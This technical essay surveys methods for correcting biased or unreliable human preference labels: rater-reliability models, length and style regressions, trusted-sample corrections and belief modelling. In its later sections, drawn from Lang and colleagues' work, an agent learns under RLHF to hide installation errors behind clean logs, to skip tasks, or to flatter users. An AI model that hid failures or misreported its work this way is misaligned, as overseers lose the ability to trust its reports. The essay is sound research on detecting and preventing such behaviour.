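Horter and colleagues argue that recognising a bias should be easier for a language model than avoiding it, because its training text contains discussions of biases. *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) tested the related ability to spot passages that are likely to trigger a bias in a reader. Two trained annotators marked such passages in 50 news articles for nine biases, and a third person settled their disagreements. Six frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, then did the same task.

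Given ten annotated articles as examples, the models were nearly as good as people at telling which biases an article might trigger. They scored 0.64 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect, and the two annotators scored 0.75 against each other. But the best model scored only 0.22 at finding the passages responsible, compared with 0.50 for the annotators.

Many of the models' errors came from relying on surface cues. Citing an expert counts as a trigger only if the expert's standing replaces evidence. The models found this kind of trigger in 30 articles on average, while the annotators' final list had it in 19. In one article with no triggers, all six models flagged a sentence that cited a public health agency for a fact. The models had only one-line definitions, whereas the annotators had a detailed codebook, so better instructions might help. Judging whether a rater fell for a bias is also a different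 task from judging whether a passage invites one. Still, a detector that relies on surface cues would discount good judgments that look like biased ones.

The detector may also share the raters' bias. Three of the four language-model judges examined in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) were biased by answer length. Such a judge could treat a long wrong answer as thorough and give it a low D, which is the swapped case in the table. Developers may be able to repair the detector, but only for biases they have thought to look for. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) describes directions in the internal activity of open-weight judges that correspond to length bias and position bias, and uses them to switch those biases off.

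### Finding doubtful labels without a detector

Developers can also look for doubtful labels in the preference data itself. Huang, Zong and colleagues, in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), give more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agree. They measure disagreement by entropy, which is highest when the votes split evenly. If the weight is one minus the entropy, four equally reliable raters who split three to one get a weight of 0.19, and four who agree get a weight of 1. This makes sense for random errors but not for a bias the raters share, because a stronger shared bias makes them agree more and so gives their wrong answer more weight.

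Another clue is that the trained model confidently contradicts a label. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) first trains a model on all the labels unchanged. It then gives each label a weight w, the probability that the label reports the true preference rather than its opposite. A label with w = 1 counts in full, and one with w = ½ counts for nothing, like a judgment with β = 0. Below ½, the label counts as evidence for the answer the rater rejected. The method leaves w at 1 unless the model strongly contradicts the label. It then retrains the model with the new weights and repeats the process.

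They tested this on about 20,000 comparisons after flipping 10 to 30% of the labels at random. As the share of flipped labels rose, the win rate of ordinary direct preference optimisation against a model trained on the unflipped data fell from 45.9% to 34.5%, while the new method's win rate stayed between 53% and 55%. The new method lowered the weight of only about 30% of the flipped labels, and at least half of the labels whose weight it lowered had not been flipped.

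Luo and colleagues show that even someone who knew the true difference in reward, and knew that half of all labels were reversed, would have a probability of 1 / (1 + e^|gap|) of misjudging whether a label was reversed, where the gap is that difference in reward. The probability is 27% when the gap is 1 and 5% when it is 3. Errors on close comparisons are therefore hard to find from individual labels, whatever the algorithm.

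Random flips are also noise, and bias is harder to correct. In simulations where the flips depended on an irrelevant feature, ordinary training learned a preference about 34 degrees away from the true one. The new method reduced this only to 32 degrees, compared with 9 for training on correct labels. It also has to start by assuming that most labels are right, because reversing every label and replacing every w with 1 − w fits the data equally well. On data like Horter and colleagues' three-to-one labels, it would start from the biased preference and treat the correct labels as suspicious. Only information from outside the labels, such as a detector or known answers, can help there.

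### The evidence that discounting throws away

Even a good detector can't do what inverting the bias does. Suppose 100 of the raters who add 1.5 units for length judge each of two pairs. In the first pair, the short answer is better by 1 unit, and 38 raters choose it. In the second, the long answer is better by 1 unit, and only 8 raters choose the short one.

Suppose the detector assigns D = 0.9 to every choice of a long answer and D = 0.2 to every choice of a short answer, with k and θ as before. In the first pair, the short answer has a total β of 36.2 and the long answer has 1.1, which is the right order. In the second pair, the totals are 7.6 and 1.7, so the short answer wrongly ranks first again. If the detector instead assigns the same D to every judgment, because length could have influenced all of them, the long answer ranks first in both pairs.

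The difference between 38 and 8 shows that raters thought better of the short answer in the first pair than of the one in the second. Discounting the votes for long answers loses most of this information. Subtracting the known bias uses it, which is how the worked example ranked the answers correctly in both pairs.

When all the raters make the same mistake, discounting their judgments can at most leave the two answers level, by setting β to zero. The reward model can then rank them correctly only by generalising from other questions.

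With a finer-grained β, part of a judgment can still be used. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot asks a person to choose between two possible movements, and each feature of the movements has its own β for each question. If the person probably didn't pay attention to a feature, its β is zero, and the choice counts as evidence only about the other features. This works for raters who overlook something important, but not for raters who are swayed by something irrelevant, such as an answer's length. Setting the β for length to zero would mean assuming that length had no effect on their choices, so the reward model would have to attribute their preference for long wrong answers to some other quality, such as incorrect arithmetic.

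## Estimating each rater's reliability and the biases raters share

When several people judge the same items, their disagreements help show who is careless. Statisticians have used this since the 1970s to estimate each rater's accuracy without knowing the right answers. The method works when raters make different mistakes, but when they all make the same ones, developers need other evidence, such as measurable features of the answers or a small set of judgments they trust.

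### Estimating error rates without the answers

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) wanted to combine medical histories that several doctors had taken from the same patients. They described each doctor with a table of error rates. For each possible true answer, the table gives the probability that the doctor will record each possible answer. One doctor might miss few real symptoms but report many that aren't there, while another might do the reverse.

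Nobody knows the true answers or the tables, so the method estimates them in alternation:

1. Guess the true answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's answers with the guesses to fill in that rater's table, and count how common each true answer seems to be.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each possible answer for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

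This method is expectation–maximisation, or EM, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure". Each round fits the recorded answers at least as well as the last. But *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) notes that the result is only locally optimal, so a bad first guess can lead to a bad final answer.

Step 3 can overturn a majority. Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time says A, two raters who are right 60% of the time say B, and the two answers are equally likely beforehand. Each rater's vote has a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the rater's accuracy. The total weight for A is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and the total weight for B is 2 × ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.81. A leads by 1.39, which makes it 80% likely to be right. At least six of the weaker raters would have to agree on B to outweigh the strong one.

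This example uses a single accuracy for each rater, which *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) calls the one-coin model. A full table for a question with five possible answers has 20 free numbers per rater, and on small datasets it often overfits.

The full table is useful when raters have individual biases. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which two raters put an item in category 1 and a third puts it in category 2. The first two mislabel 40% and 30% of category 2 items as category 1, and the third rarely mislabels category 1 items. The model gives category 1 a probability of only 0.11. This is partly because category 2 is four times as common, but category 2 would still be about 66% likely if the categories were equally common. A biased rater can be very informative once the bias is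 known, but a rater whose answers don't depend on the truth has no effect on the result.

Raters' accuracy can be estimated without knowing the correct answers, from how often each pair of raters agrees. For a rater with accuracy p on questions with two equally likely options, let c = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a rater who guesses and 1 for a perfect one. If raters err independently, two of them agree on a share (1 + c₁c₂) / 2 of the questions. The 90% rater above would agree with each of the two 60% raters on 58% of questions, and those two would agree with each other on 52%. The only accuracies that give these three agreement rates are 90%, 60% and 60%, or their mirror image, 10%, 40% and 40%. This ambiguity is the simplest of several formal limits on identifying types of rater, and people usually resolve it by assuming that most raters do better than chance.

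### Adding raters to the Bradley–Terry model

Preference data consists of comparisons, so researchers estimate a reward for each item instead of a true category. They have added terms for the rater to the Bradley–Terry model in several ways. The table gives the probability that rater s prefers item i to item j.

| Model | Probability of preferring i to j |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann with competence | σ(β_s × (r_i − r_j)) |
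| Crowd-BT | β_s × σ(r_i − r_j) + (1 − β_s) × σ(r_j − r_i) |
| Factor-BT | σ(γ_s) × σ(r_i − r_j) + (1 − σ(γ_s)) × σ(b_s · x) |
| BARP | σ(r_i − r_j + θ_s × (δ_i − δ_j)) |

The first model gives each rater one β, whereas the methods in the previous section gave one to each judgment. In Crowd-BT, β_s is the chance that the rater answers according to the true rewards rather than their reverse. The two models differ most on easy pairs. With a reward gap of 5, a Crowd-BT rater with β_s = 0.6 picks the better item only 60% of the time, while a Boltzmann rater with β_s = 0.5 picks it 92% of the time. Crowd-BT therefore suits raters who sometimes misread the instructions, and the Boltzmann version suits raters who can't see small differences.

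Factor-BT accounts for irrelevant features of the task, x, such as which side of the screen an item is on. Rater s judges by quality with probability σ(γ_s), and otherwise by those features, using the rater's own weights b_s. BARP models bias toward a group of items, where δ_i is the bias associated with item i's group and θ_s sets how strongly it affects rater s. This bias is an additive shift, like the 1.5 units for length in the worked example.

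### Learning rewards and reliability together

A common way to measure raters' competence is to test them on questions with known answers, but such questions cost money and don't always exist. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, August 2026) estimates rewards and competence from the comparisons alone. It uses the Boltzmann model and lets β_s run from −1 to 1. A rater at −1 prefers the worse item as reliably as a rater at 1 prefers the better one.

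Fitting both sets of numbers at once is hard because they multiply each other inside a logistic function. The researchers add an auxiliary variable for each comparison (a Pólya–Gamma variable) that turns the logistic function into a quadratic one. Their algorithm, BoRaEM, then alternates between estimating these variables and updating the competences and rewards, each of which has an exact formula. The competence update is

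β_s = Σd / (2 × Σκd²)

The sums run over rater s's comparisons, and d is the current estimate of how much better the chosen item is than the rejected one. κ, the expected value of the auxiliary variable, starts at ¼ if β_s starts at zero. If a rater makes ten comparisons between items 1 unit apart and picks the better item seven times, then Σd = 7 − 3 = 4 and Σd² = 10, so the first update gives β_s = 4 / (2 × ¼ × 10) = 0.8. If the rewards stay fixed, further rounds bring β_s to 0.85, and σ(0.85) is 0.70, the rater's actual success rate. When the algorithm updates the rewards, it treats each choice by a rater with a negative β_s as evidence for the rejected item.

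Only the products of β_s and the rewards matter, so the researchers fix the scale of the rewards. The mirror image remains, because reversing the sign of every reward and every β_s also leaves the products unchanged.

Shejole and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, any solution the algorithm finds to the update problem within a round is close to the best one, up to an error term. Over many rounds, the fit improves until it reaches a stationary point, which may not be the best fit overall. The theorem covers only rewards between −0.1 and 0.1, a range so narrow that even the best rater prefers the best item to the worst only 55% of the time. The number of comparisons required also grows with the number of raters times the number of items. In the larger of their two real datasets, that product is about 37 million, but there are only 250,249 comparisons, so the experiments are better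 evidence than the theorem.

In that dataset, 4,091 people judged which of two faces was older, using 9,150 photographs of people whose ages are known. In the other dataset, 624 people made 11,763 comparisons between pairs drawn from 472 passages, judging which passage was harder to read. The table shows the share of pairs that each method put in the right order.

| Method | Faces | Passages |
|---|---|---|
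| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| BARP | 79.08% | 68.19% |
| Factor-BT | 79.16% | 69.47% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| HBTL (Boltzmann model, older algorithm) | 79.20% | 69.53% |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% |

Modelling the raters made almost no difference on the faces dataset, though the people who collected it had already removed raters who failed test questions. It helped by 1 to 2 points on the passages dataset, where Crowd-BT did best. BoRaEM uses the same model as HBTL and has nearly the same accuracy. Its main advantage is speed, as it took under 7 seconds on the faces dataset while HBTL took 83.

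The benefit is clearer when many raters are bad. Shejole and colleagues added simulated raters who clicked at random, always chose the same side or deliberately gave wrong answers, until these made up 44% of the total. Ordinary Bradley–Terry and BARP got much worse, while the Boltzmann methods held up best. So estimating competence would help a developer little if its raters are already reliable, but could help a lot if it buys judgments from an open marketplace.

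None of the methods got above about 79% on faces. Limited data may be part of the reason, since each photograph appeared in about 55 comparisons on average. But some people look older than they are to nearly everyone. Giving more weight to careful raters won't correct that mistake if they all make it.

### Why agreement can't reveal a shared bias

Dawid and Skene's method relies on the strong assumption that raters' answers are independent of each other once the true answer is fixed. This assumption fails when raters share a bias. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes it as the method's key assumption.

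Suppose the two weaker raters both judge by length. Each is still right 60% of the time and still agrees with the strong rater on 58% of questions, but the two now agree with each other on 90% instead of 52%. From these agreement rates, the earlier formula gives estimated accuracies of 59% for the strong rater and 95% for each of the other two. When the strong rater disagrees with both of them, the model assigns a probability of more than 99% to the pair being right, but the strong rater is actually right in 85% of those cases.

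The method treats the bias as expertise, which is worse than ignoring it. Passonneau and Carpenter make the same criticism of the agreement statistics that many projects use to check data quality. Two raters who always give the wrong answer to a yes/no question agree perfectly. They also mention a project in which annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names, which raised their agreement.

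Comparisons have the same problem. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that Bradley–Terry training finds the rewards whose predictions come closest to the preferences in the data, including any bias in them. BARP's bias term doesn't solve this when θ_s is the same for every rater, because each item's reward and its group's bias then always appear as a sum, and the data can't determine how much of the sum is bias.

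Some shared biases are easier to separate from answer quality because they depend on something developers can vary without changing the answer. If raters favour whichever answer is on the left, developers can show each answer on the left half the time and measure the difference. They can't vary an answer's length this way, because that would change the answer itself.

### Regressing on length and style

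Model leaderboards partly avoid this difficulty because they score models rather than individual answers. A model's answers vary in length from question to question, so a regression can estimate the effect of length separately from the model's strength.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied this to a test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The original test left length uncorrected because people showed similar biases on the data its developers had analysed. Developers of other models could then raise their scores just by making answers longer. The correction fits

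log-odds of winning = model strength + length effect + difficulty of the instruction

The length effect levels off, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. After fitting, the researchers set the length effect to zero and recalculate the win rate to estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

Before the correction, one GPT-4 model's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether it was told to be concise or detailed. Afterwards it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with 38 models the evidence for an improvement is moderate (p = 0.07). The correction also created a new way to cheat, because a developer could truncate the answers a model was bad at and the regression would attribute the losses to length.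 Dubois and colleagues added a mild penalty on the length coefficient so that the regression attributes poor results to the model before attributing them to length.

The regression can't help if a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's. It then has no answers of equal length to learn from, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out, so the corrected score is an extrapolation.

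It is also hard to tell whether the corrected scores are closer to the truth. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared them with human judgments of GPT-4's answers under different prompts. For concise answers, the win rate was 10.8% from people, 16.0% from the uncorrected test and 35.2% from the corrected one. In the two other cases, the corrected score was also further from the human one than the uncorrected score was. But people's own preference for longer answers affects the human win rates, so the comparison can't show whether people undervalued the concise answers or those answers left out things that mattered.

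Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models, applied the same idea to human votes in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists as features in the Bradley–Terry fit. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (word pieces) therefore differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. Length had by far the largest effect. With style controlled, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

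Subtracting the fitted effect removes everything correlated with length, including any real benefit. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that explains its reasoning, which makes the answer both longer and better. Suppose that raters add 1.5 units for length, as in the worked example, and that longer answers are in fact 0.5 units better on average. The regression will estimate the length effect at about 2 units. Subtracting 2 still puts both of the example's pairs in the right order, but if the real benefit were over 1 unit, the correction would rank the better long answer below the short one.

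It is even less clear whether a preference for a certain tone is a bias. In a 2025 extension, Arena, as the site is now called, added emoji and tone to the features. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which looks like a bias. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the model to insult them, in which case an insulting answer deserved to win.

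Agreement with the user is even harder to control for, because agreeing is right when the user is right. Developers need to control only for agreement with mistaken beliefs, so someone has to know which of the users' beliefs are mistaken. Subtracting the effect of all agreement would train a model to contradict people, but leaving the effect in lets training amplify any flattery that gets rewarded.

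Arena still extends the regression when it finds a new bias. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), in March 2026 it began turning 10% of ordinary chats into votes between two models. It found that these voters favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. In May it added a feature for each bias to the regression. To deal with careless voters, since September 2025 it has simply dropped the votes of users whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous. In August 2025 it also went back to the plain Bradley–Terry model for search answers because style affected those votes differently, which suggests that a length effect measured on one kind of question may be wrong for another.

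### Correcting with a small trusted sample

A regression measures what raters like, but developers still have to decide how much of that is bias. They can settle this with trusted judgments, which might come from experts with plenty of time, automatic checks or questions with known answers.

A developer can estimate a single shared bias from a small sample. If raters judge 25 pairs of equally good answers that differ only in length, the 95% margin of error around the worked example's bias of 1.5 is about 1 unit, which is just small enough for the correction to put both of that example's pairs in the right order. With 100 pairs, the margin falls to about 0.5. Real biases vary between topics and raters, so a developer would need a sample like this for each kind of question.

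Developers can also correct for a bias without identifying it. Suppose that cheap judgments on 10,000 pairs of answers favour the longer answer 62% of the time. The developers also obtain trusted judgments on a random 200 of those pairs. On these 200, the cheap judgments favour the longer answer 60% of the time and the trusted judgments 45%. The cheap judgments are therefore 15 points too high, and the corrected figure for all the pairs is 62 − 15 = 47%. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Because the 15-point correction comes from only 200 pairs, it could be off by 5 points or more in either direction, and collecting more cheap judgments wouldn't make it more accurate.

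Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, a September 2026 paper, accept some bias in return for a smaller random error. Their method works on gradients, the adjustments that each batch of data makes to a model during training. It computes three of them: T from the trusted labels, C from the cheap labels on the same examples, and U from the cheap labels on all the other examples. It then combines them as

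a × T + b × U + (1 − a − b) × C

With a = 1 the cheap labels' bias cancels out completely. With a smaller a, a share 1 − a of it remains. If cheap labels are unlimited, the best choice is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the bias, n is the number of trusted labels and S measures the random variation that the cheap labels can't explain. Take B² = 0.01 and S = 1. With 50 trusted labels, S/n is 0.02 and the best a is one third. The expected squared error is then 0.0067, compared with 0.02 for full correction. With 5,000 trusted labels, the best a is 0.98. So correcting only part of a bias is sensible when developers have measured it poorly, and they should correct more of it as their trusted data grows. In practice nobody knows B or S, so the method adjusts a and b during training, using estimates from the data.

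Most of the paper's experiments simulate bad labels with random flips, which are noise. The most relevant test uses smaller reward models as the source of cheap labels. These models disagreed with people mostly about style, such as wordiness and formatting. The researchers kept human labels for 5% of roughly 80,000 comparisons and measured how often the trained reward model agreed with human choices on new pairs. "Full correction" in the table is an earlier method that keeps a = 1.

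| Source of cheap labels | Its agreement with people | Trusted labels only | All labels pooled | Full correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained model | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align did best in every row, including the last, where adding labels from an untrained model raised accuracy from 66% to 71%. That model agrees with people half the time, so its labels should contain no information about their preferences. Some of the advantage must come from something else, perhaps steadier training, or from chance. The gains in the other rows may therefore overstate how well the method corrects bias.

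The trusted labels in this test are also ordinary human preferences. ABC-Align pulls an AI judge toward them, so if the people who gave them like long answers, it pulls the judge toward long answers too. Correcting a bias that people share requires trusted labels from a better source. The paper's experiment on school mathematics comes closer to this, because an automatic check scored 5 to 30% of the problems and a less accurate reward model scored the rest. Accuracy on new problems was 72.1% with the fewest checked answers and 75.2% with the most, and at each level it was 1.5 to 2 points higher than with the full correction.

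The theory also requires the trusted examples to be a random sample of all the examples. This is easy to arrange in mathematics, where a program can check any answer. It is harder when experts can settle only the easier questions. Raters are probably less biased on those, so the correction would be too small for the rest.

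## Modelling what a rater believes the system did

The corrections so far measure a bias without identifying its cause. One common cause is that raters are wrong about what the system did. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that people trained to grasp a ball by choosing between pairs of video clips. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball, so it only appeared to be grasping the ball.

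These raters had ordinary values. They wanted the robot to grasp the ball and chose the clips in which they thought it had. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. Showing raters more information is the simplest remedy, but someone first has to notice what the raters are missing, and nobody can inspect everything when an AI agent runs thousands of commands.

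The alternative is to leave the raters' view as it is and interpret their judgments differently. A high score for the fake grasp is poor evidence about that clip, but it is good evidence that people value grasping. To use it that way, developers need a model of what the raters believed. (Learning from demonstrations raises a related problem, when people misunderstand how the world responds to their actions.)

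### When raters see only part of the behaviour

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns from raters who see only part of what the system did. In their model, a rater sees an observation, such as a log file, and forms a belief, which assigns a probability to each thing that could have happened. The rater judges the behaviour by its average reward under that belief, with the usual Boltzmann errors. Standard RLHF assumes that raters saw everything, so with enough data it trains the system to maximise how good its behaviour looks to them.

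In one of their examples, an agent is installing CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics cards. It can skip the installation, attempt it normally, or attempt it with error messages hidden. An empty log could therefore mean the agent skipped the step, or the installation failed and the agent hid the error. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −5 and skipping 0, and half of all attempts succeed. Installing normally is then worth 1 on average, and installing with errors hidden is worth 0.5.

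A rater who thinks the two explanations of an empty log are equally likely will value it at −2.5. Hiding errors then looks worth (6 − 2.5) / 2 = 1.75, so RLHF trains the agent to hide them. To prevent this, raters would have to think an empty log is more than 80% likely to conceal a failure, because only then would it look worse to them than a visible error.

In the other example, the agent is installing NumPy, a Python library, and the normal log is empty unless something goes wrong. The agent can also print a long log that proves success, which raters would rather not read. Suppose a success with an empty log is worth 5, a success with a long log 4, a failure −5 and skipping 0, and 90% of attempts succeed. The table shows both tasks. The sceptical rater thinks there is a 90% chance of failure when the CUDA log is empty and a 50% chance of success when the NumPy log is empty. The trusting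 rater puts the chance of failure for CUDA at 50% and the chance of success for NumPy at 90%.

| Agent's choice | True average | As it looks to a sceptical rater | As it looks to a trusting rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA: skip | 0 | −4.5 | −2.5 |
| CUDA: install normally | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CUDA: install, hiding errors | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| NumPy: skip | 0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| NumPy: install quietly | 4 | 1.75 | 3.55 |
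| NumPy: install with a long log | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

Scepticism among raters solves the CUDA problem, but on the NumPy task it leads the agent to print long logs. If raters are trusting, the agent skips installing NumPy altogether. With these numbers, no level of trust makes a quiet installation the agent's best option, because skipping always produces a silent log and a real attempt sometimes produces an error. In Lang and colleagues' simulations of this task, the agent also switched from long logs to skipping the installation as raters became more trusting.

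Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure by comparing a policy (a rule for how to act) with the best one. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better to raters than the best policy does and they overestimate it more, on average. It shows *overjustification* if raters underestimate it less than the best policy but it is actually worse. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything. Hiding errors is an example of deceptive inflation, and the long log is an example of overjustification. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving they did last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next step.

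They prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever RLHF's preferred policy isn't truly optimal and the truly optimal policy isn't one that RLHF prefers. The argument is short. Let J be a policy's true average reward and J_obs the average reward it appears to have. Then

J_obs − J = average overestimation − average underestimation

The policy RLHF prefers has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so J_obs − J is larger. Overestimation must therefore be higher, or underestimation lower, or both. Higher overestimation together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation together with the lower J is overjustification.

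The theorem assumes that the same behaviour always produces the same observation, and that RLHF has enough data to learn exactly how good each behaviour looks to the rater. It also applies to direct preference optimisation. It doesn't show how often RLHF will select the wrong policy, or how much worse that policy will be.

The raters' beliefs also have to depend only on what they see. If a rater knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, overestimates and underestimates would cancel out on average. But training changes the policy. Raters may have correctly learned that an empty log usually means the agent skipped a step, but this stops being true once the agent learns to hide errors.

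### Correcting for a belief the developers know

If the developers know what raters believe the system did, they can include those beliefs in the human model. They then fit the rewards to predict each choice from the average reward under the rater's beliefs, not from the reward of what really happened.

Lang and colleagues tried this on the CUDA and NumPy tasks, using two settings for each task and simulated raters whose beliefs they had specified. Standard RLHF failed to find the best policy in all four cases, while the corrected version found it in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the raters' choices had not fully determined the rewards.

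The remaining failure was on the CUDA task. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors, so we can learn only the average value of those two outcomes from the rater's choices, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each is. A reward function that values success with the command enormously, and success without it correspondingly little, fits the choices perfectly and still trains the agent to hide errors. Lang and colleagues also construct a case in which a reward function that fits the choices leads to worse behaviour than standard RLHF.

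They also find that when the choices do determine the rewards, a small error in the assumed belief leads to only a small error in the inferred rewards, so the developers don't need to know the belief exactly.

The larger obstacle is writing the belief down, because this model needs a probability for every possible sequence of computer states, given every possible log. Real raters have opinions only about the few things they care about, such as whether the software works, and Lang and colleagues suggest modelling those opinions instead.

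### Separating real features from believed ones

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop that suggestion. They describe each run of a system by its features. For each run, λ lists the features it really has. For each observation, ε lists the features the rater believes are present. The rater's values are a list of rewards, one number r_f for each feature f, so that

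true value of a run = Σ λ_f × r_f

feedback on a run = Σ ε_f × r_f

The rewards are the same in both formulas. The rater's only mistake is about which features are there.

Suppose there are two features, "works" and "clean log", with rewards of 3 and 1. The rater believes the software works whenever the log is clean, but can tell from a messy log whether it works.

| Run | Real features (works, clean log) | Believed features | True value | Feedback |
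|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working, clean log | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Broken, clean log | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Working, messy log | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Broken, messy log | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Standard RLHF treats the feedback as accurate, so it ranks a failed run with a clean log above a successful run with a messy one.

Now suppose the developers know what this rater believes, but have feedback only on clean logs. The feedback is always 4, so they can infer that the two rewards add up to 4. The rewards could be 3 and 1, but also 4 and 0, 0 and 4, or 10 and −6. A broken run with a clean log could be worth 1, 0, 4 or −6.

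The rater also gives 3 to a working run with a messy log, so "works" is worth 3 and "clean log" must be worth 1. A broken run with a clean log is therefore worth 1, although the rater gives it 4 every time, believing that it works. We can infer this even if the rater never catches the system hiding a failure.

Lang and Forré express what is left undetermined as

Λ(ker E ∩ V)

E turns a list of rewards into the feedback on every observation, using the believed features. Its kernel, ker E, contains all the changes to the rewards that leave every piece of feedback the same. With clean logs only, these changes add some amount t to the reward for "works" and subtract t from the reward for "clean log". V is the set of reward lists that the developers consider possible, so ker E ∩ V contains the allowed changes that don't affect the feedback. Λ turns a list of rewards into the true value of every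 run, using the real features, so applying it to those changes gives their effect on the true values. Here they change the value of a broken run with a clean log by −t, which could be any number. With the messy log included, the kernel contains only t = 0.

The ambiguity vanishes when every allowed change that preserves the feedback also preserves all the true values. Lang and Forré call a belief model with this property *complete*. If V places no limits on the rewards, a belief model is complete exactly when the real features of every run are a weighted sum of feature lists that the rater believes on some occasion. For example, the broken run with a clean log has features (0, 1), which equals (1, 1) − (1, 0), and the rater believes each of those two lists on some occasion.

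The example treats feedback as scores. Comparisons show only differences between scores, so the developers would also need raters to compare a working run with a broken one when both have messy logs.

Lang and Forré also consider raters who never believe that any program has a security hole. The reward for a hole then never enters the feedback, and more feedback of the same kind won't help. The developers would need either programs in which raters do recognise a hole or prior knowledge that holes are bad, which they could build into V. Prior knowledge can be wrong, though. If the developers had assumed that a clean log is worth nothing in itself, the feedback of 4 would have removed all ambiguity but given them incorrect rewards of 4 and 0.

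Errors in ε matter too. Suppose the rater is only 90% sure that a clean log means success. The feedback is then 0.9 × 3 + 1 = 3.7. Developers who assume the rater is certain will infer that a clean log is worth 0.7, which is close to the true value of 1. If the rater is only 50% sure, the feedback is 2.5, and they will infer −0.5. The system would then learn to avoid clean logs, although it would still learn that working software is better than broken software.

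### Covering the rater's beliefs without matching them

Developers are unlikely to think of exactly the features the rater has in mind, but Lang and Forré show that they don't have to. One belief model *covers* another if, for every list of rewards in the second, some list in the first gives the same true values and the same feedback. If the developers' model covers the rater's and is also complete, any list of rewards in it that fits the feedback will give the true values.

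To see why, call the rater's true values G and the feedback F. Because the developers' model covers the rater's, it contains some list of rewards that produces both G and F. The developers may find a different list that also produces F. Switching from one list to the other doesn't change the feedback, so by completeness it doesn't change the true values either. The list they found therefore also produces G.

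A model covers the rater's if one fixed linear formula turns its features into the rater's, for both the real features and the believed ones. Suppose that the developers record whether a program passes its tests, whether it starts on the user's computer, and whether its log is clean. The rater combines the first two into whether the program "works", and counts it as half working if only one of them is true. If the rater's rewards are 3 for working and 1 for a clean log, rewards of 1.5, 1.5 and 1 in the developers' model match them for every program, even if the developers don't know that the rater thinks in terms of "works".

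Adding features makes it easier to cover the rater's beliefs but harder to achieve completeness. If raters always assume that a program starts if and only if it passes its tests, their feedback shows only that the rewards for starting and for passing tests add up to 3. A program that passes its tests but doesn't start could be worth 1.5, 3 or any other number. The same feedback was enough to determine the rewards when there were only two features.

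### Building the belief model from a foundation model

Covering matters because it may allow developers to use features that nobody wrote down. Lang and Forré make a preliminary proposal to take them from the internal representations of foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind current AI systems. In outline, it would work as follows:

1. Give a foundation model the full record of a run, and use its internal activity as the list of real features.
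2. Give an adapted version of the model only what the rater saw, so that its internal activity represents what the rater believes, and use this as the list of believed features.
3. Fit one reward to each internal feature, so that the believed features predict the rater's feedback.
4. Apply the same rewards to the real features, and train the system on the resulting scores.

A developer who can detect broken software behind a clean log would do better to tell the rater than to use this method, if the information is in readable form. But a network may represent things that nobody knows how to translate into words, and this method would use them without translating them.

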